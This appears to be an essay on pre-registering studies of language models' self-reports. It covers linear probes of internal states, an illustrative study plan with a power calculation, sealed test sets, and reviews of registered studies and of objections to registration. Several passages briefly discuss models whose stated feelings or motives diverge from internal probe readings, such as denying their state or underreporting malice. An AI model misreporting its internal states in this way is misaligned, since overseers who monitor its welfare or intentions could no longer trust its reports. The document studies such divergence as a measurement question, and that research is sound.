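He didn't set a threshold for a negligible effect in advance. Instead, he reports the smallest threshold that the data support, 0.15 percentage points above guessing. This is a fair way to describe precision, but readers still have to judge whether so small an advantage matters. That is easy here but might not be in a smaller study.

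### What registration can't repair

A pre-registered probe can still be invalid. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), which examines how language models represent quantities, registered its full plan on OSF, including a rule for choosing a layer by how well a linear probe fitted the activations there. The probe had 4,096 dimensions and only 26 data points, so it fitted perfectly at every layer and the fit gave no basis for choosing one. Testing the probe on separate data would have avoided this.

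Pre-registration doesn't make observations independent. If a plan treats 400 turns from 40 conversations as 400 independent observations, the researcher can follow it exactly and still get far more false positives than the stated 5%.

A registered prediction can also be too easy to confirm, and a prediction of sign alone usually is. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* registered a riskier, numerical prediction of 0.435 ± 0.03 for the main result of its experiment with groups of models. No theory of self-reports is precise enough for that yet, but a researcher could at least register which probe the rating will follow most closely.

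A pre-registered rule can be wrong. To check his linear probes, Ferrara retrained them on shuffled labels and compared the best shuffled result with a fixed limit. The best result rises with the number of shuffles, so a more thorough check is more likely to fail. Ferrara's check failed, and he reports this, explains the mistake and uses a better test. This is more useful than hiding the failure or rejecting a good probe because of a bad rule.

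### A plan for one study

The plan below is for a study of one open model. The wording and thresholds are illustrative.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | In everyday conversations, the model's happiness rating rises with its own happiness probe score, and follows it more closely than it follows another model's score for the same text. |
| Models | We will name the exact revision and numerical precision of the model, and of a control model from another developer. |
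| Conversations | We will hold 1,600 conversations on different everyday topics, each with five replies. We will generate the topics after registration and remove near-duplicates before running any. |
| Question | After the fifth reply we will ask: "How happy do you feel right now, from 0 (very sad) to 9 (very happy)? Answer with one digit." The rating is the expected value from the digit probabilities. |
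| Probe reading | We will average the score over the tokens of the fifth reply, before the question appears. |
| Layer | We will use the layer that best separates happy from sad answers in 200 texts that we used neither to fit the probe nor in the conversations. Ratings will play no part in the choice. |
| Unit of observation | One conversation. |
| Coefficient | Spearman's rho, with a 95% confidence interval from a bootstrap over conversations. |
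| Tail | Two-tailed, because a negative correlation could mean that training taught the model to deny its state. |
| Smallest size of interest | A rho of 0.2, and a difference of 0.1 from the control. |
| Exclusions | If the ten digits together have a probability below one half, we will replace the conversation with one from a reserve list. We will also report rho with these conversations included. |
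| Control comparison | We will run the same transcripts through the control model and subtract the rating's rho with that model's probe from its rho with the model's own probe. The control probe must separate happy from sad texts at least as well. |
| Correction | None for the two main tests, because the claim requires both to succeed. We will use a Bonferroni correction for three secondary tests with the interest, focus and impulsivity probes. |
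| Result for the claim | The interval for rho lies above 0.2 and the interval for the difference lies above 0. |
| Result against the claim | The interval for rho lies below 0.2, or the interval for the difference lies below 0.1 and doesn't lie above 0. Any other result leaves the claim undecided. |

Detecting a correlation of 0.2 takes only 194 observations. The plan needs many more because it has to distinguish correlations above 0.2 from smaller ones. Suppose that the true rho is 0.13, the value that Martorell found across everyday conversations at the start of the first reply. The power calculation then goes as follows:

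1. For rho, the standard error on Fisher's scale is about √(1.06/(n − 3)), which is 0.0258 for 1,600 conversations.
2. On the same scale, 0.2 becomes 0.203 and 0.13 becomes 0.131. The gap of 0.072 is 2.79 standard errors.
3. The upper half of the confidence interval takes up 1.96 of these, which leaves 0.83.
4. The probability that the whole interval lies below 0.2 is therefore about 80%.

If the true rho is 0.27, the whole interval has about an 82% chance of lying above 0.2. The power of the control comparison depends on how strongly the two models' probe scores correlate. If they correlate at 0.5, the study has roughly a 97% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1.

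The probe reading comes before the question because Martorell and Bianchi found that asking for a rating shifts the score. Every conversation has the same length, so drift over turns can't create a correlation. The control comparison accounts for the tone of the text, which both models read. As in Song and colleagues' comparison, a better result for the model's own probe wouldn't prove privileged access.

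Requiring two tests to both succeed can't raise the false positive rate above that of either test, so the main tests need no correction for multiple comparisons. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* uses the same logic for one of its hypotheses, which counts as confirmed only if all nine versions of the test are significant. A researcher who would claim success if either test succeeded does need a correction.

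### Cheap data, open weights and changing models

Clinical trials have an obvious time to register, before the first patient receives treatment. Research on language models doesn't, because a researcher can quickly generate 1,600 conversations, look at the correlation, register a plan and generate them again. Søgaard and colleagues give the example of Hippocrates, who has two hypotheses, studies ten soldiers with brain lesions, and then registers only the hypothesis that fits. His registered prediction is a description of data he has already seen.

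Open weights make it harder to rule out that researchers ran the planned analysis before registering it. Anyone can download the model and try the analysis on published prompts, and nobody can prove that they didn't. If the model always picks its most probable token, the confirmatory run will reproduce the earlier results almost exactly.

Fresh prompts largely solve the problem of researchers seeing results before they register a plan. If another person writes the topics after registration, or a public random draw selects them from a very large list, the researcher can't have seen the results on them, so the prompts act as a sealed test set. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) opened its test data only after fixing the plan, and its analysis stops if any script differs from the registered version.

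In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used a sealed test set to study how well models predict their own behaviour. They chose their prompts on development data, wrote down what they expected, and scored the test data once. Nine of the 13 expected outcomes occurred. When a model saw the exact test questions, its predictions correlated at 0.24 with its behaviour. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave a correlation of 0.28, so the predictions showed no sign of special self-knowledge.

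Researchers have sometimes seen part of the data before they pre-register a plan. Labelling the weaker commitments in the plan then gives readers more information than the word "pre-registered" alone. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) fixed its plan on 20 July 2026, when the values for one model were known but before five further sets were extracted. It settled some analysis details on 25 July, after the extraction but before grading any comparison, and labels these as a weaker commitment.

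A company can update or withdraw a hosted model between the pilot and the main study. The model under study will usually be an open one with a fixed revision, because outsiders can't read a hosted model's activations, but the simulated user and the judge are often hosted. The plan should name their dated versions and include a few standard prompts to run at the start and end to reveal any change. Compressing an open model to save memory also alters its activations, so Ferrara never pools compressed and full-precision runs.

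### Registered studies of self-reports

At least two registered studies compare what models say with an internal measurement. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked models factual questions and then had a simulated user contradict the answers. Tran compared the confidence the models stated with the output of a probe that Tran fitted to predict whether the first answer was correct and then left unchanged.

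The registered pilot had two hypotheses, and both failed:

- **The probe would predict correctness better than stated confidence after misleading persuasion.** The advantage was 0.06, with a confidence interval that included zero.
- **Stated confidence would rise under persuasion while the probe's estimate would not.** Stated confidence fell by 0.17.

A fall in confidence is easy to explain afterwards, since a model might well become less sure when it meets disagreement. Without the registration, Tran could have presented this explanation as the original prediction. He reports both failures and labels everything else exploratory except two later registered studies of how persistent errors respond to correction and evidence.

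*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares the motives that models express with internal readings of those motives. Its first registration predicted that the internal reading of a competitive motive would exceed the expressed one in models trained to follow instructions. The study lists several departures from this plan, including reading the internal state at a different position, adding texts to the probe's data, and adopting a new bootstrap after a first look at the results. After making these changes, it registered again, froze the analysis code and collected new responses. The new values were within 0.02 of the earlier ones and supported one hypothesis for the duty-based and prosocial motives and another for the individualistic and competitive ones.

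When researchers depart from their registered analysis, the best remedy is to run the changed analysis on new data. If they only disclose the change, readers know that the error rate may be higher than stated, but not by how much. Undisclosed changes are worse, because readers will discover them only if someone compares the article with the registration.

There doesn't yet seem to be a registered study that correlates a model's ratings of its own feelings with a probe.

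### Objections to registration

Søgaard and colleagues present the arguments for and against pre-registration as a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic. The sceptic says that much language research starts from curiosity about a model, not from a hypothesis. He cites a study that found multilingual BERT transfers knowledge best between languages of similar structure, and asks how anyone could have known in advance which comparisons would be interesting. The supporter replies that exploratory work doesn't need pre-registration. The sceptic also worries that pre-registration will become a badge of honour and push students towards safe, predictable experiments.

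Research on self-reports needs exploration. For example, it would have been hard to plan for the effect of the rating question on the probe before anyone had measured it. But the claim that a model's ratings follow its state should be tested in a pre-registered study, even if the idea came from exploration, because people may rely on it when they monitor the model or assess its welfare.

The sceptic also points out that registration before data collection would allow only one registered study per dataset, while most language research reuses existing datasets. The supporter answers that more new test sets would be good. For self-reports, creating a new dataset is a small burden because it requires only new conversations.

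Rubin (2020) makes a more fundamental objection in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?* Registration provides *historical transparency*, which shows how a study differs from its plan. Rubin thinks readers instead need *contemporary transparency*, which shows how the study's analysis compares with other reasonable ones, planned or not. Researchers can provide this by explaining their choices, publishing their data and code, and showing whether their conclusions hold under other analyses. If a researcher tests 20 colours of jelly bean and reports only that green ones are linked to acne, readers can find the other 19 in the published data.

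Rubin also argues that a plan doesn't improve a theory. A researcher can stretch a flexible theory to fit almost any result, but the reasoning will usually be incoherent or contrived, and readers can notice this without a registration. He cites Szollosi and Donkin (2019) in support. This seems right for Dadfar's "mirror" words, since registering the link with slow swings wouldn't have made the reasoning behind it stronger.

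Rubin's alternative works best when readers can repeat the analysis. They can do this with Dadfar's data but not with Anthropic's interviews, because outsiders have no access to the activations of Claude models. A dated list of planned correlations would be especially helpful for the interviews.

Readers also can't tell from published data whether the researcher would have chosen a different test if the data had come out differently, a problem known as forking paths. Rubin considers this unimportant if the hypothesis follows from independent theory and evidence, but readers who want to treat the p-value as an error rate still need to know how the researcher chose the test.

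### Held-out data and multiverse analysis

Held-out data can protect against overfitting without registration. Tran found that his probe's score rose when a model repeated a wrong answer, which suggested that the probe tracked the model's commitment to the answer and not the answer's truth. The score rose in all 24 combinations of model and dataset, but he had fitted each probe on the same questions he tested it on. When he refitted the probes without the test questions, the rise in Qwen2.5-7B shrank only from 0.38 to 0.32, and it also held up in Llama-3-8B. It didn't hold up in the other four models he checked, and in two of them the score fell.

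A researcher can split the data after the fact, as Tran did, and still learn which results were artefacts of fitting. But the error rate is exact only if the researcher uses the held-out half once. Someone who tries ten layers on that half and reports the best one has used it to choose the layer, so the error rate is no longer exact. Pre-registration works well with a held-out test because it can record the single analysis in advance.

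*Multiverse analysis* repeats a test under every reasonable combination of choices. A happiness study with four ranges of layers, three ways of averaging over tokens, two exclusion rules and two correlation coefficients would need 48 analyses. If nearly all of them give a correlation between 0.15 and 0.25, the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice. If only five are significant, readers should ask what those five have in common.

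The 48 results come from the same conversations, so they aren't independent, and the share that are significant isn't a p-value. To get a p-value, the researcher can shuffle the ratings among the conversations, rerun all 48 analyses, and repeat this many times to see how often chance alone produces at least as many significant results.

Neither method removes a shared cause such as cheerful topics. The correlation from such a cause will appear in all 48 analyses and in held-out conversations, so a study still needs a control such as the second model in the plan above.
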